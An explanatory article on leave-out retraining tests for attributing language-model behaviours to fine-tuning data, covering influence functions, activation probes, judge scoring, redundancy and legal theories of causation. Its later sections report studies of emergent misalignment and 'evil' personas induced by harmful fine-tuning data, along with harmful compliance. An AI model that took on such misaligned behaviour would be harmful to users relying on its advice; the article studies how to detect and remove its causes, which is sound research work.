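# Leave-Out Retraining Tests and Substitutable Fine-Tuning Data

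## What is a leave-out retraining test?

A leave-out retraining test checks whether particular training examples cause a behaviour in a language model. Researchers remove the suspected examples from the training data, retrain the model, and measure how much the behaviour changes. If the behaviour goes away, the removed examples were needed for it. If it stays, they may still have contributed to it in the original model, because other training data may be able to produce the same behaviour.

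Suppose a company fine-tunes a chatbot and it picks up an unintended habit of telling users "your feelings are valid". The developers want to know which of their tens of thousands of example conversations are responsible, so that they can delete them. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, studied this phrase in a model built on OLMo 3, a family of language models for which the research institute Ai2 publishes both the weights and the training data. Only about 0.2% of their fine-tuning documents had the word "valid" together with words like "feelings" or "concern", but deleting the tenth of the data that ranked highest for the behaviour did not make the phrase any rarer.

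### The stages of training

"Training data" can refer to the data used in any of a modern language model's several rounds of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. Mid-training continues this on a smaller, selected mix. For OLMo 3, this mix had 100 billion tokens and concentrated on mathematics, code, instruction-following and worked reasoning. The next phase lengthens the text the model can handle, and Wolfe's *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance* lists three stages after that. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on prompts with example responses, making those responses more likely. Preference tuning, usually through direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one accepted and one rejected. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses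 and a reward signal scores them.

The boundary between mid-training and SFT is blurry. A model that has seen instructions and reasoning traces in mid-training already has some practice at being an assistant before SFT begins. The developers' report, *Olmo 3* (2025), describes how they also ran filters built mainly for SFT data on mid-training data.

Retraining a whole model takes a lot of compute, so many of these experiments use low-rank adapters (LoRA). LoRA freezes the original weights and trains only a correction to each weight matrix, which is the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-64 correction has about 3% as many numbers as the matrix itself. Rosser and Lee trained a rank-64 adapter on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of OLMo 3's SFT data. Adapters also make it easy to start over, because the experimenter can discard one and train another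 on the same frozen model.

### Four ways to rank the examples

Testing every possible subset of 25,000 examples is impossible, so researchers use an attribution method to choose which ones to delete. An attribution method is any procedure that scores each training example by how much it seems to contribute to the behaviour. Four families of attribution methods are relevant here.

Influence functions come out of robust statistics in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought them to deep learning in 2017. The idea is to imagine turning one example's weight in training up or down very slightly, letting the model settle again, and seeing how far the behaviour moves. Calculus gives the slope of that relationship without any retraining. For a behaviour score $B$, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, use a formula of this form:

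$$I(z) = -\,\nabla_\theta B(\theta^*)^\top \; H^{-1} \; \nabla_\theta L(z,\theta^*)$$

Here $z$ is the training example, $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and $\theta^*$ for their values at the end of training. The loss $L(z,\theta^*)$ measures how badly the model predicts $z$, and its gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ is the direction in which that prediction gets worse fastest. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss over the whole training set, and it describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse of $H$ converts it into a change in the parameters. This change is smaller in directions where the loss curves steeply, because the rest of the data constrain the parameters more there. The remaining term, $\nabla_\theta B$, describes how the behaviour changes as the parameters change. The minus sign reflects the fact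 that training moves the parameters in the direction that reduces the loss. A positive $I(z)$ means that the example promotes the behaviour.

*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes how to use the slope to estimate the effect of deleting an example. The example has weight $1+\epsilon$, so $\epsilon=0$ is ordinary training and $\epsilon=-1$ is training without it. The estimate comes from extending the slope at $\epsilon=0$ in a straight line to $\epsilon=-1$. With $N$ training examples and $H$ taken from the average loss, the predicted fall in $B$ is $I(z)/N$.

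The derivation of that straight line assumes that training has reached a true minimum, with the loss curving upwards in every direction. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that neural networks usually violate this assumption. The Hessian is also far too large to invert, since a model with seven billion parameters would need a matrix with seven billion rows, so practical versions approximate it. EK-FAC, the most common version in this literature, builds the approximation layer by layer from much smaller matrices. Gradient similarity leaves out the Hessian and compares only the direction of two gradients. A behaviour score from a grader has no gradient, so Paulo and colleagues sample ten responses to each test question, grade them, subtract the question's average grade, and weight each response's gradient by the difference. The result contrasts responses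 that show the behaviour with responses that don't.

Activation-based scores are cheaper. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a text. Rosser and Lee took prompts that bring out the behaviour, measured how activations on them differed between the model before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the differences into a single direction $v$. A training document $x$ then gets the score

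$$s(x) = v^\top\big(h_{\text{after}}(x) - h_{\text{before}}(x)\big)$$

where $h(x)$ is the average activation on the document and $v$ has length one. A document scores highly if fine-tuning shifted the model's processing of it in the same direction. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* applies a related idea to preference data: it compares the behaviour's direction with the difference in activations between the accepted and the rejected response of each pair.

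A probe, in the sense that Rosser and Lee use, is a small classifier that takes activations as input. They had a larger OLMo model write responses that strongly showed the behaviour and responses that strongly lacked it, and trained a logistic regression to tell the two apart. The score of a training document is how far its activations lie on the "shows it" side. (Goodfire uses "probe" for its averaged direction, with no classifier involved, so the border between the two families depends on who is writing.)

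In the last and simplest family of methods, a language-model judge scores each training document against a description of the behaviour. Rosser and Lee used a scale from −5 to 5 and told the judge to ignore topic and look for response patterns that could indirectly reinforce the behaviour. In *DATE-LM*, a benchmark of attribution methods, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) found that language-model classifiers matched or beat more elaborate methods in some applications. A judge can cost more than other methods, however. To rank 378,000 preference pairs, Goodfire spent about $30 with its activation direction, not counting the cost of building it, $320 with a gradient-based method and $500 with a judge.

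Only influence functions are designed to estimate what would happen if an example were missing. The other three methods measure similarity, either between activations or between a document and a written description. An example can closely resemble a behaviour but do little to cause it, or contribute a lot without resembling it much.

### The test, step by step

The experimenter first has to measure the behaviour as a number. For each behaviour, Rosser and Lee wrote 100 test questions and a grading rubric, which another language model applied to the answers. For validated feelings, an answer scored +5 if it prominently told the user their feelings were valid and −5 if it dealt only with the facts. $B(D)$ is the average score of the model trained on dataset $D$.

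Next, an attribution method scores every example in $D$, and the experimenter removes the set $S$ of the $k$ highest-scoring examples. Rosser and Lee removed the top 10% in one pass and the top 25% in another.

Then the experimenter trains again on what is left, from the same starting model and with the same recipe. Continuing from the already fine-tuned model would not do, because the deleted examples have already left their mark on it. Which model counts as the start depends on where the behaviour arose. Rosser and Lee went back to the mid-trained model, since they were studying SFT. Goodfire was studying harmful compliance that appeared during preference tuning, so it went back to the model as it stood after SFT. The effect of removing $S$ is

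$$E(S) = B(D) - B(D \setminus S)$$

where $D \setminus S$ is the dataset without $S$. A positive effect means that the behaviour weakened.

On its own this number is hard to interpret. A smaller dataset usually means fewer training steps, and a model that has had less fine-tuning may show less of everything that fine-tuning brings out. So the experimenter also removes a random set $R$ of the same size and retrains again. This is matched random removal. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) has a simple way of doing it: shuffle the training set, drop the first so many examples, and start from the same pretrained weights as every other run. The selection advantage is what the ranking achieved beyond chance:

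$$A(S) = E(S) - E(R) = B(D \setminus R) - B(D \setminus S)$$

Suppose a chatbot scores 3.0 after training on all the data, 2.0 without the top-ranked tenth, and 2.2 without a random tenth (invented numbers). Removing the top-ranked tenth lowers the score by 1.0, but removing a random tenth lowers it by 0.8. The ranking therefore accounts for only 0.2, which is the difference between the two deletion scores and doesn't depend on the full-data score. Whether 0.2 is distinguishable from zero depends on the number of questions and training runs.

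Paulo and colleagues also run the test in reverse, deleting the lowest-ranked examples instead of the highest. If the scores are informative, the behaviour should be stronger after this deletion than after a random one.

### Why retraining is the reference standard

Attribution scores are, in effect, predictions about retraining. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the prediction this way: a model trained without the chosen examples will no longer show the behaviour. Researchers can test this by retraining the model without those examples. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) treats full retraining without the top-ranked examples as the ground-truth definition of influence, and uses it to validate a measure that takes less compute. The test is needed in practice because influence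 estimates can be unreliable. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which they corresponded only weakly to the results of actually filtering or reweighting a language model's data.

Retraining measures only the effect of removing a particular set of examples while keeping everything else. That effect can be very different for one example, a large group, or a random half of the data.

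The classical version, leave-one-out retraining, removes a single example. Cook and Weisberg described it in 1982. It is nearly useless for a large model because the effect of one example is tiny, and two training runs on identical data differ anyway because of random choices such as the order of the examples. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) deals with this by averaging over many runs and treating the average like a treatment effect in a medical trial. This takes a lot of training. To measure 50 single removals, *LoRIF* (2026) trained one model on the full data and 50 models with one example removed, and repeated this for 50 random seeds. That took 2,550 training runs, even though the model was small and the training set had only 1,024 sequences.

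Removing a top-ranked group, as in the steps above, gives a larger signal and is closer to what a developer wants to do. The size of the group matters a good deal. In *DAUNCE*, Pan, Ye and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on 20,000 instruction-following examples and compared two attribution methods by deleting increasing numbers of the examples each ranked highest. The methods' results differed clearly only after at least 5,000 examples, a quarter of the dataset, were gone.

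Random subsets can also be used to test an attribution method across the whole dataset. Bae and colleagues draw 100 of them, train models on each, and measure the results. They predict each result by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in the subset. The rank correlation between predicted and measured results is called the linear datamodeling score. It can be fairly high even if there is no short list of examples whose removal would stop the behaviour. Matched random removal also selects examples at random, but only as a control.

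The left-out set can also be chosen without an attribution method. Sindlinger and colleagues pick a property, either a grammatical construction or a fact, and train one model on the full text and another on the text with every sentence containing that property removed. They check whether influence functions point to the removed sentences only if the full model has learned the property and the reduced model has not. They acknowledge that a model might piece a property together from other material, in which case no filter isolates it.

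### Elicitation, teaching, redundancy and substitutability

Four terms describe what the deleted examples might have been doing.

Elicitation is fine-tuning that makes a latent behaviour, one the model could already produce but rarely did, appear by default. Teaching is fine-tuning that gives the model a behaviour it could not produce before. Suppose one hotel receptionist grew up speaking Portuguese but answers everyone in English, and another knows no Portuguese. The first starts greeting Brazilian guests in Portuguese after one suggestion from the manager, while the second needs a year of evening classes. Before the suggestion and the classes, a guest would have noticed no difference between them. Similarly, *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) notes that a latent capability and an absent one can produce identical performance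 before fine-tuning. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026), which calls teaching "creation", separates the two by what a model can practically produce within a finite budget of attempts. Strict possibility would not separate them, because a language model gives almost any sequence of words some tiny probability.

Redundancy means that several training examples teach the same thing, so a model can still learn it when one of them is removed. Yu and colleagues define redundancy as documents that state the same fact with different wording and examples, and they found that it also disrupts the ranking itself. They fine-tuned models on invented facts and raised the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50. The share of the right documents that EK-FAC placed at the top fell from 0.70 to 0.45, and the share for TRAK, another gradient-based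 method, fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1.

Substitutability is looser, and harder to spot by reading the data, because examples with different content can each produce the same behaviour. Similarly, someone who swims and cycles every week stays fit by cycling if the pool closes. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* concludes that attribution methods that simulate removing a few examples suit behaviours that depend on a few examples, but are a poor fit where any large enough part of the data would have produced the behaviour.

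## Why can removing a real cause leave the behaviour unchanged?

Deleting training examples may leave a behaviour unchanged because the attribution method picked the wrong examples, but this can also happen when it picked exactly the right ones. Toy models small enough to work out by hand show how the second case arises, regardless of how good real attribution methods are.

### When one example is enough

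Suppose a training set contains $n \geq 2$ examples that can each produce the behaviour alone, and the model shows the behaviour only if at least one of them is present. Deleting one example leaves $n-1$ others, so the behaviour doesn't change and each example's leave-one-out effect is 0. The effects therefore sum to 0, even though the examples together account for all of the behaviour.

The Shapley value divides the credit differently. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to share out the proceeds of a joint venture, and Ghorbani and Zou applied it to training data in 2019. Imagine starting with none of the examples and adding them one at a time in a random order, retraining after each addition. An example's credit is the change in the behaviour when it arrives, and its Shapley value is the average of that credit over all possible orders:

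$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \big[\,B(P_i \cup \{i\}) - B(P_i)\,\big]$$

Here $P_i$ is the set of examples that come before example $i$ in a given order, and $B$ is the behaviour score of a model trained on the set in brackets. In this toy model $B$ is 0 for the empty set and 1 for every other set, so only the first example in each order raises the score. Each example comes first in $1/n$ of the orders, so its Shapley value is $1/n$. With ten examples, each value is 0.1, and they add up to 1, the score for the full set.

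The drawback is the number of training runs. An exact calculation requires the score for every subset of the examples, and ten examples have 1,024 subsets. With thousands of examples, researchers can only sample some of the orders.

You also can't predict the effect of a deletion from Shapley values. In a version of the toy model where the behaviour appears only if all $n$ examples are present, the last example added gets all the credit. Each example comes last in $1/n$ of the orders, so each Shapley value is again $1/n$. But deleting a single example removes the behaviour in this version, whereas it had no effect in the original.

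### When there are more examples than the behaviour needs

Most behaviours come in degrees. A simple curve for this is

$$r(m) = 1 - e^{-m/t}$$

where $r$ is the share of answers that show the behaviour, $m$ is the number of contributing examples, and $t$ sets how many it takes. With $t = 500$, each additional example closes about one five-hundredth of the remaining gap to 100%. The first 500 examples bring the rate to 63%, and the next 500 to 86%.

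Two hypothetical datasets each have 25,000 examples, the size of Rosser and Lee's sample. One has 10,000 contributing examples and the other has 600. The experimenter deletes a quarter of each dataset, or 6,250 examples, as in the larger of Rosser and Lee's two deletions. A perfect attribution method ranks every contributing example above all the rest.

| Contributing examples | Rate with all the data | After deleting the top-ranked quarter | After deleting a random quarter |
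|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 99.94% | over 99.99% |
| 600 | 69.9% | 0% | 59.3% |

In the dataset with 600 contributing examples, the deletion removes all of them and the behaviour disappears. In the other dataset, all 6,250 deleted examples were contributing to the behaviour, but the 3,750 that remain are enough to produce it. The ranking was perfect in both cases. Deleting the first 8,800 of the 10,000 would lower the rate by less than ten percentage points, and bringing it down to a half would require deleting 9,653.

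Influence functions run into trouble earlier, because they estimate the slope of this curve:

$$\frac{dr}{dm} = \frac{1}{t}\,e^{-m/t}$$

At $m = 600$, adding or removing one example changes the rate by about 0.0006. At $m = 10{,}000$, the change is about $4 \times 10^{-12}$, more than a hundred million times smaller. Influence functions extend that slope in a straight line, so they predict that deleting all 10,000 examples would lower the rate by 0.00000004, when it would actually fall by 1.

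Even when the slope is tiny, the ranking stays the same if the saturation shrinks every example's score by the same factor. But the noise in the scores may not shrink with them. Paulo and colleagues' gradient, for example, depends on differences between the grades of sampled responses. If all the responses to a question show the behaviour equally strongly, the question contributes nothing. If the grades differ slightly, the differences may come from length or phrasing, and the method will then rank training examples by those.

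Retraining also adds noise. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) trained models on random subsets of a dataset, several times per subset. They divided the variance between runs on the same subset by the variance from changing the subset. The median of this ratio, $\lambda$, was 0.19 for a BERT model judging whether a sentence answers a question, 0.39 for GPT-2 trained on Wikipedia text, and 3.43 for a small image classifier. They show that when $R$ runs are averaged per subset, the remaining noise lowers the measured correlation between predictions and results by a factor of $\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}$. For the image classifier, a perfect attribution method would get a correlation of only about 0.47 from single runs and 0.77 from averages of five.

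The ratio depends on the data as well as the model, because its denominator is how much the behaviour changes when the data changes. In the saturated toy dataset, any random half of the examples gives almost the same rate as any other. The denominator is therefore close to zero, and even modest retraining noise outweighs the effect of changing the data.

Part of the difficulty comes from measuring in percentages. The log-odds of the behaviour, $\ln\frac{r}{1-r}$, fall a long way, from about 20 with all 10,000 examples to 7.5 after deleting 6,250. An experimenter might see this fall by reading the probability of a specific word directly from the model, but grading 100 answers would most likely give 100 out of 100 both times.

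### Two unlike sets, either of which is enough

The examples that keep a behaviour going need not look like the ones that were deleted. Let set $A$ be conversations about bereavement, in which the assistant tells people their feelings are valid, and let set $B$ be soothing replies to customers with late parcels. Assume that either set can give the model the habit. (They might do it by strengthening the same persona, a bundle of traits that the model associates with one kind of speaker, but the logic is the same whatever the mechanism.)

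| Training data | Does the behaviour appear? |
|---|---|
| Everything | Yes |
| Everything except $A$ | Yes |
| Everything except $B$ | Yes |
| Everything except $A$ and $B$ | No |
| $A$ alone | Yes |
| $B$ alone | Yes |

A set of examples is necessary if the behaviour disappears without it, and sufficient if training on that set alone produces the behaviour. $A$ and $B$ are each sufficient but not necessary. Together they are both necessary and sufficient. Some sets are necessary but not sufficient, such as the examples that teach a model to answer questions at all. Without them the model doesn't validate anyone's feelings, but they don't teach it to do so.

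A leave-out test of $A$ measures whether $A$ is necessary for the behaviour, and also whether the rest of the dataset is sufficient for it. If the behaviour remains after $A$ is removed, the remaining data are enough to produce it. This is a positive finding about examples the attribution method didn't select.

Whether $A$ is necessary or only sufficient also affects what a developer can infer from seeing the behaviour. On the standard theory in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions*, $A$ is necessary for the behaviour exactly when the behaviour is sufficient for concluding that $A$ was there. If $A$ is only sufficient, something else could have produced the behaviour, so a developer who sees it in a finished model can't conclude that $A$ was in the training data.

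Deleting one set at a time can't distinguish $A$ from a set $C$ that has no bearing on the behaviour, such as algebra problems, because removing either one changes nothing. Shapley values do distinguish them, giving a half each to $A$ and $B$ and 0 to $C$. Training on each set alone also works, as does removing pairs if the experimenter picks the right pair. Ten candidate sets make 45 pairs. If three different sets can each produce the behaviour, removing any pair leaves it unchanged, and there are 120 triples to try.

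Even a good attribution method can lead to the wrong deletion. Suppose $A$ and $B$ have 300 examples each and the experimenter deletes the top 300. If the method ranks all of $A$ first, all of $B$ remains. A method that divides the top places evenly leaves 150 examples of each, which may well be enough to produce the behaviour. The experimenter would have to delete about 600 examples to have a chance of removing the behaviour, but does not know that number in advance.

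### Two fires and twenty-six mills

Courts have faced this problem for over a century. They usually use the but-for test, under which the defendant's conduct caused the harm if the harm would not have happened without that conduct. A leave-out retraining test applies the same test to training data, with the advantage that researchers can retrain the model without the data and observe the result.

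The but-for test fails in cases of overdetermination, where more causes are present than are needed to produce the effect. Wright (2001), in *Once More into the Bramble Bush*, discusses *Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway*, a 1927 Wisconsin case in which two fires merged and burned down the plaintiff's house. Either fire alone would have destroyed the house, so the but-for test wrongly implies that neither contributed. Wright concludes that the test works well for identifying causes but can't be relied on to rule them out, and the same is true of leave-out tests.

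American law first addressed this problem by counting a force as a cause if it would have been sufficient without the competing one. This rule handles the two fires, but not *Warren v. Parkhurst*, a 1904 New York case. Twenty-six mills had each discharged too little sewage into a creek to do any harm alone, but the combined stench made the plaintiff's land useless. No single mill was necessary or sufficient for the injury, and the court held that all of the defendants had caused it, though no one of them had.

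*Causes and Conditions* (Mackie, 1965) helps explain how removing a real cause can leave the outcome unchanged. Its example is a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. The short circuit wasn't necessary, because an overturned stove could have started a fire too, and it wasn't sufficient, because the fire also needed flammable material nearby and no sprinkler overhead. Mackie calls the short circuit an INUS condition, "an insufficient but necessary part of a condition which is itself unnecessary but sufficient". In symbols, the fire happens if and only if ($A$ and $X$) or $Y$, where $A$ is the short circuit, $X$ is the flammable material and the missing sprinkler, and $Y$ covers all the other ways for the house to catch fire.

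Fine-tuning data fit this pattern well. A set of examples $A$ produces a behaviour only together with some $X$, which includes what the starting model can already do and the training recipe. Other data supply $Y$.

But Mackie also thought that a statement like "$A$ caused the fire" usually implies that no other sufficient condition was present. When two bullets from a firing squad pass through a man's heart at the same moment, neither bullet meets this requirement, because the other was enough to kill him. His death required only that at least one of them hit him. Mackie didn't see this as a problem for his account, since people do hesitate to say that one of the bullets caused the death. He left open whether to extend the word "cause" to such cases.

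Wright did extend it in *Causation in Tort Law* (1985) with the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set", which refines an idea from Hart and Honoré's 1959 book on causation in the law. In the 2001 wording, a condition contributed to a result if and only if it was necessary for the sufficiency of some set of conditions that actually existed and was sufficient for the result. The wording had become more careful in response to objections from Fumerton and Kress, who nevertheless call Wright's analysis the most successful and influential in its area in *Causation and the Law* (2001).

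Under the NESS test, the defendant's fire is a cause because the fire, fuel and oxygen are together enough to burn the house down without the other fire, while the fuel and oxygen alone are not. The colour of the arsonist's hair ribbon (pink in Wright's example) is not a cause, because any set of conditions that is sufficient with it is also sufficient without it. If it takes ten mills' discharges to ruin the land, any ten of the 26 mills form a sufficient set that becomes insufficient when one is removed. Each mill belongs to such a set, so each is a cause.

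The dataset with 10,000 contributing examples is a larger version of the creek. Say that the behaviour counts as present when at least half of the answers show it. On the curve above, 347 contributing examples are enough for this and 346 are not. Every one of the 10,000 belongs to some group of 347, so every one passes the NESS test, although an experimenter could delete any 9,653 of them without ending the behaviour. (The test doesn't measure how much each one contributed. For that the Shapley value is more useful, and it gives each example one ten-thousandth of the total.)

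The NESS test also suggests a way to check whether $A$ contributed, which is to remove the suspected substitutes and then train on the remaining data with and without $A$. If the behaviour appears only with $A$, then the smaller dataset is sufficient to produce it, and $A$ is a necessary part of that dataset. Response replacement, which keeps the prompts and changes the responses, can reveal things about redundant data that deletion alone does not.

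Such an experiment shows what $A$ can do, which isn't always what it did in the original training run. Wright separates duplicative causes, like the merged fires, from preempted ones. If the other fire had burned the house down first, the defendant's fire would have been preempted and caused none of the damage. Mackie has a similar example in which only Smith and Jones cause a crime, although their boss would have sent other people if they hadn't committed it.

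Either pattern could occur in fine-tuning. The usual training loss changes the model less the more confidently it already predicts the next word. If the bereavement conversations came first and taught the habit thoroughly, the parcel replies would have added little, like the late fire. If the developers shuffled the data, as they usually do, both sets would have taught the habit from the start. Deleting one set leaves the behaviour intact in either case, so the test can't distinguish them.

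The result of a leave-out test also depends on what its runs have in common. Mackie points out that every causal question presupposes a "causal field", the background against which the cause is supposed to make a difference. Exposure to radiation may explain why a man has skin cancer now when he didn't before, but not why he has it when other exposed men don't. In a leave-out test of fine-tuning data, the background includes the starting model. Every run begins from that model, so its contribution can't show up as a difference between runs, however large it is.

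### Redundancy makes the ranking worse too

The toy models assumed a perfect ranking, but real rankings get worse as redundancy increases. The cleanest evidence comes from CATT, the Controlled Attribution Benchmark, for which Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a four-billion-parameter language model, on invented facts. Because the facts were absent from pretraining, the model could only have learned them from the fine-tuning documents.

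In the main task, each fact states that a made-up function always returns a particular made-up value. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote up to 50 documents for each of 50 facts, in seven genres including tutorials, test files and cheat sheets. The researchers asked about each function in a format that none of the documents used, and had each attribution method rank all the training documents for that question. With $N$ documents per fact, recall is the share of that fact's documents that rank in the top $N$. A random ranking would get 0.02.

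| Documents per fact | Passes over each document in training | TRAK recall | EK-FAC recall | EK-FAC recall with both fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 40 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 30 | 7 | 0.08 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 4 | 0.07 | 0.45 | 1.00 |

TRAK's recall collapsed, while EK-FAC's fell less evenly. With five or more documents per fact, the models answered every test question correctly, so the rankings failed even on facts the models knew. BM25, a standard keyword-search formula with no access to the model, found every document because each function's name is unique. Jiao and colleagues found a similar gap on real facts with ten supporting examples each. For the one-billion-parameter model Pythia, keyword search placed 78% of the right examples in the top 50, while EK-FAC placed 13%.

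Yu and colleagues trace the failure to what they call dilution. Only a few tokens in a document state the fact, and the standard score averages over all of them, including the filler. The loss function makes this worse. For a token to which the model gives probability $p$, the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla L_{\text{CE}} = (1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{log-odds}}$$

where $L_{\text{log-odds}}$ is the negative log-odds of the token. Once the model has learned a fact, it predicts the token that states it with near certainty. At $p = 0.99$ the factor $1-p$ cuts the gradient to a hundredth, so the most relevant token in the document has hardly any effect on the score.

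Saturation from the factor $1-p$ is related to the flat slope in the toy model, but it is more damaging. A flat slope in the measured behaviour scales down the scores of all training documents together, whereas $1-p$ differs from token to token and so changes the order of the documents.

Yu and colleagues fix this by computing the gradients with the log-odds loss, which removes the factor, and scoring each document by the average score of its ten highest-scoring tokens. They tested the simplest gradient method on a harder version of the task, which adds decoy documents worded like the test questions. Recall rose from 0.01 to 0.30 when they kept only the top ten tokens, to 0.35 when they changed only the loss, and to 1.00 when they did both. Standard TRAK doesn't score individual tokens, and changing its loss alone left its recall at 0.07 with 50 documents per fact.

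Dilution explains why the fix works, but it explains less well why recall falls as documents are added. Training always took about 1,000 steps, so a model with one document per fact trained on that document 200 times, while a model with 50 trained on each only four times. Redundancy therefore rose as repetition fell. Plausibly, a model memorises both the fact and the filler after 200 passes, so the factor $1-p$ shrinks both. After four passes, it would have learned the fact from 50 versions but not memorised the filler, which would then dominate the average. The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly.

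The fix also helped less on a second task with invented sorting rules, such as sending a suitcase to one queue if it has a red strap and to another if it doesn't. There, EK-FAC's average recall rose from 0.19 to 0.55. Evidence for a rule is spread over more of the document than evidence for a single value. Evidence for a conversational habit like validating feelings is probably spread even more widely, but CATT tests only one-token answers, so it can't show how well the fix would work on such a habit.

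A better ranking doesn't remove the redundancy either. Yu and colleagues also ran a leave-out test on real facts, using a small model, mT5, and about 1.56 million training examples. They picked 50 facts that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards. Annotations in the dataset mark 11,522 examples as stating one of these facts. Models retrained on the full dataset answered 86% of the 50 questions correctly on average, and deleting all 11,522 examples lowered accuracy by only 9 percentage points.

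Deleting the same number of examples from the top of EK-FAC's ranking, with both fixes, lowered accuracy by 46 points, although the deleted examples included only 28% of the marked ones. So most of the examples the retrained models depended on did not state the facts. Yu and colleagues found that some of the highest-ranked examples teach the pattern of answers for a whole type of question. Consistent with this, the deletion lowered accuracy on other facts of the same types by 14 points but barely affected accuracy on facts of other types.

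## When does removing the highest-ranked examples work?

Deleting top-ranked examples and retraining has weakened several behaviours, including harmful advice, compliance with harmful requests and the repetition of planted false facts. The reductions range from about a ninth to almost all of the behaviour. Much of the variation seems to come from the remaining data, which could still produce the behaviour in some experiments and counteracted it in others.

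### Interchangeable examples can still be unequal

Fine-tuning a model on narrowly harmful examples can make it behave harmfully on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Paulo and colleagues asked whether all the harmful examples contribute equally to it, using three datasets of wrong advice about cars, careers and education. In one example from the career set, a digital strategist wants to take a marketing course, and the answer is to avoid formal education and post on social media at random.

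OLMo 3 7B-SFT was fine-tuned on 5,900 examples from one dataset at a time, then asked each of 44 questions ten times. The questions ranged from "hey I feel bored" to how to put out a pan of burning oil. A second model scored each answer from 0 to 9 for alignment with human values, and scores below 3 counted as misaligned. It rated more than 95% of the answers as aligned before fine-tuning, and about 45% as misaligned after training on the bad career advice.

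The researchers then deleted a fifth of the career examples in several ways. For each deletion, they trained 12 models, using every combination of four random initialisations and three data orderings. For comparison with influence functions, they also ranked the examples with WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful requests and responses.

| Career examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
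|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random 20% | little change |
| Most influential 20% | about 40% |
| Least influential 20% | almost 55% |
| 20% that WildGuard rates most harmful | no significant change |
| 20% that WildGuard rates least harmful | about 47% |

Repeating some of the remaining examples to keep the number of training steps constant barely changed the results, so shorter training doesn't explain them. Rankings based on half the test questions worked as well as rankings based on all of them.

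Some examples contribute more than others, since it mattered which fifth the researchers removed. But the examples are also highly substitutable, so deleting the 1,180 most influential ones still left eight-ninths of the misalignment. In another experiment, training on a random 5% of the data, or 295 examples, produced slightly more misalignment than training on the full dataset. The deletion left 4,720 examples, which is 16 times as many.

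The choice of examples mattered more when there were few of them. Training on one selected 5% subset produced a misalignment rate of up to 60%, while another produced only 20%. When the researchers repeated examples to match the full number of training steps, the most influential 1% (59 examples) recovered most of the misalignment, while the least influential 1% barely caused any. They also split the ranked data into tenths and trained on each separately. Compared with a random tenth, the top tenth raised the rate by 20 percentage points and the bottom tenth lowered it by 20, and the rate fell fairly steadily between them.

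These findings don't fit the simple curve in the previous section, which implies that removing a contributing example can never strengthen the behaviour. The least influential examples caused some misalignment when the model trained on them alone, but removing them from the full dataset increased misalignment. Both can be true if the outcome depends on the average strength of the examples as well as their number. A mildly bad answer would then make an aligned model worse but dilute the effect of more extreme answers. Consistent with this, training on more than 5% of the data tended to lower the misalignment rate.

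Paulo and colleagues found no convincing explanation of what makes an example influential. The most influential answers tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but the correlation was moderate, and selecting examples by these traits had less effect than selecting them by influence. Part of the difference between more and less influential examples is how strongly the model learns the narrow task from them. Training on only the least influential fifth reduced bad answers within the training domain from about 95% to just under 80%.

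The most influential examples also differ between models. The researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen and Llama models, all of which became misaligned when trained on the same data. When they computed scores twice for one model with different random seeds, the rank correlation was between 0.75 and 0.85. Between models, it was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for the car advice and sometimes negative for the other two datasets. Using another model's ranking to delete examples from OLMo's training data generally had less effect than using OLMo's own. Rankings weren't clearly more similar within a model family than between families.

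An example's influence depends on the model as well as the example, so a blacklist compiled with one model may work poorly for another.

### Removal works better when the other data push back

Every example left in the career dataset was bad advice. By contrast, in *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) tested datasets in which half the examples were harmless. The harmful halves consisted of extreme political opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code and wrong solutions to maths problems. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on each mixture and had a judge score the results for "evil" on a scale from 0 to 100.

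The method keeps the influence formula but replaces the gradient of the behaviour score, $\nabla_\theta B$, with the gradient of $v^\top h(x)$, where $v$ is a direction in the model's activations that represents evil and $h(x)$ is the activation on a test response. The resulting score estimates how much a training example pushes the model in that direction. Removing the top-ranked examples substantially reduced the evil score on all four datasets, and the method did better than ordinary influence functions. A method that needs less compute, which only measured how far each training example's activations pointed along $v$, sometimes failed completely on the maths errors. It measures resemblance to evil rather than causal effect, and a wrong sum can make the model more evil without looking evil itself.

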